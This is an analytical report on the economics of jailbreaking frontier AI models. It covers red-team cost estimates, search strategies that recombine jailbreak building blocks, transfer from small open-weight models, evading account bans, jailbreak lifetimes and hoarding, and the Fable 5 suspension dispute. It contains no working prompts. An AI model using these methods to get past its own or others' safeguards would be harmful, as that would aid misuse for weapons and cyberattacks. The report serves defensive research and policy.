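People who can't write exploits depend on those who can, and exploit writers often have little reason to hurry. The work-averse attacker model explains why. Suppose an exploit works on a share θ of N computers, and owners install the patch at a rate λ. After a time t, the exploit still works on

N × θ × e^(−λt)

computers. If the number of unpatched computers halves every six months, an exploit that once worked on 100,000 computers still works on 25,000 after a year. Maintaining it costs little, so a new exploit is worth its initial cost only if it reaches enough computers that the old one doesn't. A second flaw in the same version of the same program adds hardly any.

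Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. When two attacks on the same computer were 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The second attack was more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days.

The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, both of which attackers used widely. The exploit for one was largely a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to develop. This fits the model, in which attackers would have no reason to wait if a new exploit took no work.

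Attackers also concentrate on very few flaws. Allodi reports that for most types of software, the top 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks. He suggests this is because many attackers buy the same tools. That would fit the idea that cheap tools had spread widely, but the data count attacks, not attackers, so a few busy gangs could produce the same pattern.

The reasons for the slow pace are also uncertain. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few people may be able to write exploits, or that attackers may have trouble finding suppliers. Their fullest regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. Under any of these explanations, however, unskilled attackers mostly have to rely on a small number of old exploits.

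### When a cheap tool spreads

A low price wasn't enough to make a tool popular. The leaked Zeus code was free and many exploits on the anonymous markets cost about $5, yet neither gave beginners an easy way to commit a crime. Booters were almost as cheap but had other advantages, which suggest four questions to ask about a jailbreak:

- Does it work reliably? Booter operators keep their service running when a host bans them. Somebody who buys a jailbreak and can't find another needs a seller who will replace it when the developer blocks it.
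- Can the user get help? Booters have staff who answer questions from confused customers. A jailbreak posted on a forum may be useless to a beginner who can't work out why it fails.
- How much work is left? A booter customer only has to choose a victim, but a ransomware affiliate has to break into a network. With a jailbreak, the answer depends on what the attacker must still do after getting the model's help.
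- Is it easy to get paid? Booter customers usually want to annoy somebody, so they don't have to turn anything into money, and ransomware victims pay in cryptocurrency. A thief who uses a jailbreak to steal bank passwords still needs a way to empty the accounts. Somebody who sells jailbreaks also needs a safe way to collect payment.

The amount of work a tool leaves to its user probably matters most for people without skill. Ransomware developers provide working software, support and a payment system, but their affiliates still need to get into a victim's network. The four conditions come from only a few kinds of crime, so they are more useful for identifying jailbreaks that are unlikely to spread than for predicting how many people would use one that met them all.

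## What does it cost to break a frontier model's safeguards?

Anyone who sells jailbreaks has to find a new one whenever a developer blocks the last. The most systematic estimate of what that costs comes from tests that Timm and colleagues ran for FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, then the flagship models of four leading developers.

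### A test of four models

The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from published research, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

The testers tried all 1,500 candidates on dangerous requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The full set had 72 requests per domain. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and half were less technical but openly harmful. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the testers dropped weak candidates early. A candidate had to succeed on half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on half of 24 others, before it reached the full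 set. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimate: over $14,200) |
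| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimate: over $14,200) |

The average cost is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. An attacker with the same experience would need to try one or two candidates on average, while a random search would need about 16. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages are about 2 and 56 candidates. The expert's candidates did best on the same models and in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. All 500 expert candidates came from one person, so another expert might have done better or worse.

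Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert's candidates included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version of Grok, 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Automated graders scored each answer as a success or a failure. The testers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. There may therefore be more universal jailbreaks than the table shows, and finding one may cost less.

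### The cost of the first jailbreak

The average is a poor guide for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker should expect to spend before confirming the first one:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The average number of attempts per candidate depends on how early the attacker drops bad candidates. Each candidate gets 8 attempts, and those that survive this first round get another 95, for a total of 103. If 5% of candidates survive, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts.

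The total of 103 attempts comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number that gives an attacker at least an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. Telling 75% apart from 80% would take about four times as many attempts.

The attacker has to try more candidates when good jailbreaks are rarer. If one candidate in 50 passes both stages, the attacker will try 50 on average.

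The last factor is higher when the working jailbreaks resemble one another. If there are n equally good jailbreaks, and any two share on average a fraction ρ of their distinctive building blocks, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For ten jailbreaks with an overlap of one ninth, it is 1 + 9 × 1/9 = 2. For ten identical jailbreaks, it is 10, so they count as only one.

With an invented price of 2 cents per attempt, the expected cost is

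$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50.

The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. An attacker who draws candidates at random will find one of ten jailbreaks just as quickly whether they are near-copies or distinct, so the correction overstates this attacker's cost. It makes more sense as a measure of the safeguards' strength, since a developer who fixes one weakness will probably block all the near-copies that exploit it.

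These are the estimates for the real models:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

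The two measures can differ widely. For cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, the first confirmed jailbreak costs an expected $206, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of only $24 per jailbreak. The average is the total cost divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so every additional one lowers it, including near-copies. The $206 includes the correction for near-copies, a stricter confirmation, and only partial credit for jailbreaks that work on 50% to 90% of requests. Under this model, a jailbreak that barely reaches 75% in the tests has less than a 50% chance of passing confirmation, so the attacker will often discard it and keep paying to search.

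The $24 is also lower than Grok's overall average of $58, which includes the cost of all five domains but counts a jailbreak only once even if it works in several.

Dropping weak candidates early saves a lot of money. An attacker who ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $954 for a cyberattack jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also varied the number of requests in the first stage, the 75% threshold and the strictness of the confirmation. This changed the dollar amounts a good deal but not the ranking of the models, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay.

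### What "more than $14,200" means

If every candidate jailbreak fails on a model, the testers can't calculate an average cost, but they can estimate an upper limit on the success rate. If 3 in every 1,000 candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one success about 95% of the time. A sample with no successes therefore suggests that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into a dollar cost.

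The $14,200 figure applies only to an attacker who draws candidates at random from FAR.AI's pool. It is also rough, because Timm and colleagues give the same amount for every model and domain without a success, whether or not the attacker drops weak candidates early. For the models they did break, dropping weak candidates early cut the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, so the minimum for an attacker who does this may be well below $14,200.

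Experts have found jailbreaks that random search missed. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, also withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's candidates. Yet The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, which costs $1,200 at an assumed wage of $200 an hour. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system than the one the institute broke.

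GPT-5.6 has a similar history. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model just after its release and found none. Both results can be right because the institute's experts could invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's software could only recombine known ones.

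### What the estimates leave out

Some of the building blocks are easy to find online, but an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would also need software to combine them, a large set of test requests and a reliable way to grade thousands of answers. A skilled programmer could build all this once and use it against many models, but for someone who wants a single jailbreak, building it could cost far more than the search.

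The tests also exclude adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left them out because they are expensive to run at scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. Its testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests, and three other AI models checked every apparent success. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. This suggests that a test without adaptive attacks makes Claude Fable 5 look harder to break than it is. However, the study counted successes on individual requests, so it doesn't show how often an adaptive attack produces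 a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether it was correct. An attacker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may pay for a jailbreak and get instructions that fail.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of account bans. In the $25.50 example, the attacker sends 1,275 requests, nearly all of them obviously dangerous. If the developer closes an account after 50 such requests and a new one costs $10, the attacker needs 26 accounts, which cost $260, about ten times as much as the requests. Bans add nothing if the developer doesn't monitor requests, but they could easily become the largest part of the break cost if it checks identities carefully.

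Some of these omissions make the estimates too low and others make them too high. For a beginner without tools, the real cost of breaking Grok 4.5 is probably well above $206. For an expert, the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 may be less than $14,200.

### Are safeguards getting harder to break?

FAR.AI's dollar estimates cover only a few weeks, so they can't show a trend. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models for longer and measures the working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Each jailbreak extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model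 without safeguards.

This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the domains that developers defend most heavily. The institute found much less progress in other domains and on some other developers' models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, contrasts five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer can therefore make one kind of misuse much harder without doing much about the rest. The results for Grok 4.5 look similar. Its biology safeguards held against both random search and the expert's candidates, while those in the other four domains each cost about $100 to $200 to break.

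According to the UK AI Security Institute, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and produced only one fully successful attack. The institute then developed a fully automated attack that also succeeded, which it believes was the first automated attack to do so.

The automated attack shows a weakness of counting expert hours. Once software can do the searching, attacks that used to take thousands of hours of skilled work mainly need computing power. The hours also depend on who does the work. Dollar estimates are flawed too, because they fall whenever a developer cuts its prices, even if the safeguards are as strong as before.

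Measuring the computing power needed to find a jailbreak avoids both problems, but it leaves out the skill needed to design the search. Most published figures cover what defenders spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost about $1 million. That is the total for OpenAI's search, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of finding one jailbreak.

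FAR.AI's experience also suggests the best safeguards have improved. In 2025, its staff found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those for chemical and biological weapons, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). A year later, the same developers' newest models withstood the whole leaderboard test. The two rounds of testing used different methods, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. The results seem to have impressed FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, who was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against determined misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode about the leaderboard, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

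Newer results for OpenAI point the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to measure the model's own refusals, so a real attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks in the test, and an attacker could look for others.

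Independent measurements from November still show large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

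Even at the lowest of these rates, an attacker who keeps trying could succeed. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give about a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That success might be a single answer, though, and a universal jailbreak is much harder to find.

In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, or about 330 attempts per success for the most resistant model and 9 for the least. None of these figures can be converted into FAR.AI's dollar costs, so we can't tell how far the hundredfold gap of July has narrowed. Regular testing on a common scale would help. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index that includes a test of how well refusals hold up (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

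In data from a public contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences. If that is right, a very capable model's safeguards can still cost little to break when its developer has put little effort into them.

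### How open-weight models limit the price

An attacker can choose a less well-defended model, so the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 hardly matters if Grok 4.5 can do the job. Open-weight models are even easier targets because their safeguards are so cheap to remove. Davies estimates that they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, which included cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of the same model to write many of the dangerous requests for its leaderboard test.

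Open-weight models limit what an attacker should pay to break a closed model of equal capability. Suppose that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs $50 and renting the hardware to run it costs $500, for a total of $550. The closed model requires a $100 account and $200 in fees. An attacker who cares only about cost will pay at most $550 − $300 = $250 to jailbreak the closed model, because above that price the open-weight model is cheaper. If the hardware rent drops to $350, the limit falls to $100.

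The ceiling may be even lower in practice, because nobody can ban the owner of a private copy. Some attackers will still pay more for a closed model because they want faster answers or don't know how to run their own copy.

The ceiling doesn't apply when the attack needs an ability that no open-weight model has. Using data up to late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. During those months, making a closed model's safeguards expensive to break can keep attackers out. Once an open-weight model catches up, those safeguards offer much less protection against the same attack.

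Breaking the safeguards of the best-defended closed models takes far more effort than it did in 2024, especially for biological weapons, so the premise that jailbreaks are getting cheaper is therefore wrong for these models. An attacker with the right tools can still break other closed models in several domains for a few hundred dollars or less. But the cost of getting an ability that exists today does fall over time, because an attacker who can't afford to break the newest model can wait for an open-weight model with the same ability.

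## How far does one jailbreak go?

Attackers can split the cost of a jailbreak. If finding one costs $20,000 and 1,000 people share it, each pays $20. That is less than the $58 that Timm and colleagues estimate a jailbreak costs on average for Grok 4.5, the easiest model to break in their tests. So even when a model is very expensive to break, misusing it can be cheap for people who get the jailbreak from someone else. Renters of exploit kits split costs in the same way.

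How many people can use a shared jailbreak depends on which tasks and models it works on, how good the answers are and how long it keeps working. The harm also depends on what the jailbreak lets people do that they couldn't do before.

### Other tasks and other models

A jailbreak has more potential users if it works in several domains. In FAR.AI's tests, jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one of the five domains, while the expert's more often worked in three or more. The tests may understate what an expert can do, because the expert didn't tailor the candidate jailbreaks to any particular model or domain.

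Under FAR.AI's definition, a universal jailbreak may fail on a quarter of requests even within one domain. If each request had a 75% chance of success and the failures were independent, someone who needed answers to five different questions would get all five only 24% of the time. Rewording a failed question may help but takes some skill. Broader jailbreaks are therefore especially useful for attacks with many steps.

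Many jailbreaks also work on more than one company's model. Of the expert's 500 candidates, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 candidates worked on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. Somebody who buys a jailbreak for one poorly defended model may be able to use it on another at no extra cost, but probably not on one as well defended as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

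Timm and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak's exact text from the idea behind it. Developers block texts that circulate widely, so copying one from a forum often fails. The idea may still work in a new form, so FAR.AI adapted most of its building blocks instead of copying them. Blocking the text therefore stops beginners better than experts. A beginner needs someone to keep adapting the jailbreak, much as users of the leaked Zeus program needed help setting it up.

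Some developers don't even block the text of an old jailbreak. The DeepSeek jailbreak described in *Security Stress Test* still worked on the newer model, so anyone who had it gained access to that model's abilities at no extra cost.

Transfer can also make jailbreaks cheaper to find. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. An attacker can search on a private copy of a small model, without paying the frontier developer's fees or losing accounts, and try only the most promising candidates on the frontier model. The developer would then see a few suspicious requests instead of thousands. The savings depend on how often such jailbreaks transfer, and they may transfer less often to the best-defended models, which have classifiers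 that a small open-weight model lacks.

### How much worse are the answers?

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than it would to an ordinary request. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a code or an elaborate story, which the model has to interpret while also solving the problem. Earlier studies found a large loss, which gave developers some reassurance that an attacker who got past the safeguards would have a weaker model.

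This reassurance is now mostly out of date for the strongest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 used some kind of code. The researchers used each jailbreak on multiple-choice questions from five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mainly in biology, and compared the scores with scores on the same questions without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, since a real attacker would look for the best way to use it.

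Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. An attacker who needs a fixed number of correct answers, and can recognise them, would have to ask Haiku about 50% more questions to make up for the loss, and Opus about 8% more. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

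Much of the difference arises because Opus 4.5 could decode several of the codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and a model that misreads a question has little chance of answering it correctly. Longer jailbreaks also caused larger losses.

An average over 28 jailbreaks is still misleading, because most of them hardly ever got past Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had these classifiers:

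| Type of jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complicated codes | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Almost none | Varied |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute developed, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Versions that were better at getting past the classifier caused no greater loss, so developers can't count on a stronger attack to make the model's answers worse. The institute also found that its jailbreaks extracted nearly normal answers. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. Their advice is more credible because it makes it harder for their own employer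 to argue that its models are safe.

The tax may still matter for longer tasks. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the test that required the least. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% when it had to carry out a task as an agent, taking a series of actions by itself.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors add up over many steps, though they didn't test this. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time without a jailbreak and 90% with one. It would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time without the jailbreak but only 12% with it, so a loss of about 5% per step becomes a loss of two thirds over the whole task. A jailbreak could therefore reduce performance much more for a hacker who wants a model to break into a network by itself than for somebody who asks it questions.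 But an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would lose less, and newer models may be better at this.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

A developer can block a jailbreak only after finding out about it, and each use may reveal it to the developer. The developer may also learn of it in other ways, such as from a researcher who discovers it independently.

A simple model shows how these two risks affect the cost. Suppose a jailbreak costs D to find and people use it n times a day. Each use has a chance q of exposing it, and each day there is a chance a that the developer blocks it for some other reason. The jailbreak then lasts about 1/(a + qn) days and serves n/(a + qn) attacks, so each attack bears

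D × (q + a/n).

Here are the results for invented values of D = $20,000, q = 1 in 10,000 and a = 1 in 100:

| Uses per day | Expected life | Total uses | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 days | 99 | $202 |
| 100 | 50 days | 5,000 | $4.00 |
| 1,000 | 9 days | About 9,100 | $2.20 |

Sharing a jailbreak so that it is used 100 times a day instead of once cuts the cost per use by 98%. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves only another $1.80, because heavy use exposes the jailbreak sooner. However many people share it, the cost per use can't fall below D × q, which is $2 here. Better monitoring raises this minimum. If one use in 100 exposed the jailbreak, the minimum would be $200.

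Anthropic has tried to spot more jailbreaks by keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. This lets staff study a jailbreak after somebody has used it. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy harms its relationship with customers.

Developers can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, which may include jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). More companies have a chance to discover a jailbreak that works on many models, so if they share what they find, the broadest jailbreaks may not last as long as narrower ones.

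But a developer that knows about a jailbreak may not fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, gets mixed results when it reports jailbreaks. The companies listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. In the model above, the attacker's cost depends on when the developer blocks the jailbreak, so a slow response has the same effect as slow detection.

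### Use it now or save it

An attacker who expects better models soon may prefer to keep a jailbreak secret. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) presents a simple model of this choice. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let t be the time it takes for AI capabilities to double. If the attacker waits d months, the chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−d/h). The post assumes that each doubling of capabilities adds the same amount to the value of an attack, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Relative to using it today, the expected value of waiting is

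2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

Waiting a little longer adds value at a rate of 1/t. It also risks losing everything the jailbreak is now worth, at a rate of (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t). The attacker should wait until the two are equal:

1/t = (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t).

Multiplying both sides by t × h/ln 2 gives h/ln 2 = t + d, so the best delay is

d = h/ln 2 − t.

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. A jailbreak with half-life h lasts h/ln 2 on average, so the attacker should wait only if that average life is longer than the time capabilities take to double.

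The post measures capabilities with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR looks at the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, but by November 2026 METR's estimate was about 3.6 months. With t = 3.6, the model gives these results:

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
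|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 85% | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 2.4 | 1.34 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 4.8 | 2.18 |

Waiting helps the attacker only if the half-life is longer than about 2.5 months, and the benefit is small unless it is much longer. With a half-life of 6 months, the attacker gains 34% on average by waiting but has a 44% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money now might reasonably refuse that gamble, while a well-funded group with many jailbreaks can spread the risk.

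Nobody seems to have measured the half-life of secret jailbreaks. The post cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that an undisclosed software flaw typically survives about five years before somebody discovers and discloses it. With a half-life of five years, the formula gives a wait of almost seven years, which seems far too long when AI is changing so quickly. Jailbreaks for hosted models probably don't last nearly that long.

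Competition from rivals can remove an attacker's reason to wait before using a jailbreak. Suppose patching alone would give the jailbreak a half-life of 6 months, and each of two rivals is as likely to find and expose it as the developer is to patch it. The three risks together reduce the half-life to 2 months, so the attacker should use it at once. Rivals who reason the same way will also hurry, which shortens the half-life further. This situation may be common. FAR.AI's expert relied on a small set of effective building blocks, and most of FAR.AI's blocks came from public sources, so other skilled attackers may well arrive at similar combinations.

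The result also depends heavily on how the value of an attack grows. If the value doubled every time capabilities doubled, the expected value of waiting would be 2^(d/t − d/h). For any half-life longer than t, this would keep rising, and the attacker would never use the jailbreak. If the value stopped growing, the attacker would have no reason to wait. That could happen to a thief whose main problem is finding money mules, since a better model wouldn't help much with that. The post assumes steady growth, which lies between these extremes, and its author accepts that this may be wrong in either direction.

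The argument for waiting is also weaker when attackers have other options, because a jailbreak is worth only what it adds to them. Suppose open-weight models always stay six months behind closed ones and their safeguards cost nothing to remove. Under the post's assumption of steady growth, the six-month lead is always worth the same amount, 6/t. An attacker who can use either then gains nothing by waiting, however long the jailbreak lasts. The argument is stronger for attacks that need an ability no open-weight model will have for a long time.

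The model also treats the risk of losing the jailbreak as constant, but much of that risk probably comes when the developer releases a new AI model. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before releasing it, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If a new AI model would double the value of a jailbreak, waiting for the release makes sense only if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of surviving it. That chance may be good if the developer doesn't fix known jailbreaks, but then the attacker doesn't need to keep the jailbreak secret and can use it both now and later.

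According to the post, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving jailbreaks or limiting their use. The post has no direct evidence of this, but there would be little to find if the groups were keeping their jailbreaks secret successfully. If this is happening, safeguards look stronger than they are, because the known jailbreaks are only those that somebody was willing to reveal. Some skilled hackers may not have looked for jailbreaks yet, because the models weren't useful enough to them.

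### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much a single jailbreak mattered. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to protect software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given anyone access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

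On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter cited national security but didn't explain the concern in detail, so information about it comes mainly from Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and, as Anthropic understood it, issued the order because it believed somebody could jailbreak the model.

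Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When it later tested this, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also pointed out that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release anything new.

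Part of the disagreement is about what counts as breaking the safeguards. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. It calls this the "safety margin" and says a minor jailbreak gets only into that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of Mythos and says people bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days. Both descriptions can be true, because people did get the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but the reported results weren't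 very dangerous.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because a less capable model can match Fable 5 on easy flaws even if the technique would also get Fable 5 to find difficult ones. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it hasn't published the tests that would let outsiders judge this. The government's position is harder to assess because it published no detailed case for the order.

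The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interferes more often with ordinary programming. The episode hurt Anthropic and its customers even though, by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave criminals nothing they couldn't already get from a weaker model.

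### Scoring severity

Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to describe how serious a software flaw is. The AI industry had not agreed on an equivalent for jailbreaks when the government acted against Fable 5. After restoring the model, Anthropic published an early draft of one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It applies only to cyberattacks and scores a jailbreak on four questions:

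| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
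| Discoverability: how easily can attackers get it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Anthropic can later raise the level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. For the most serious cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

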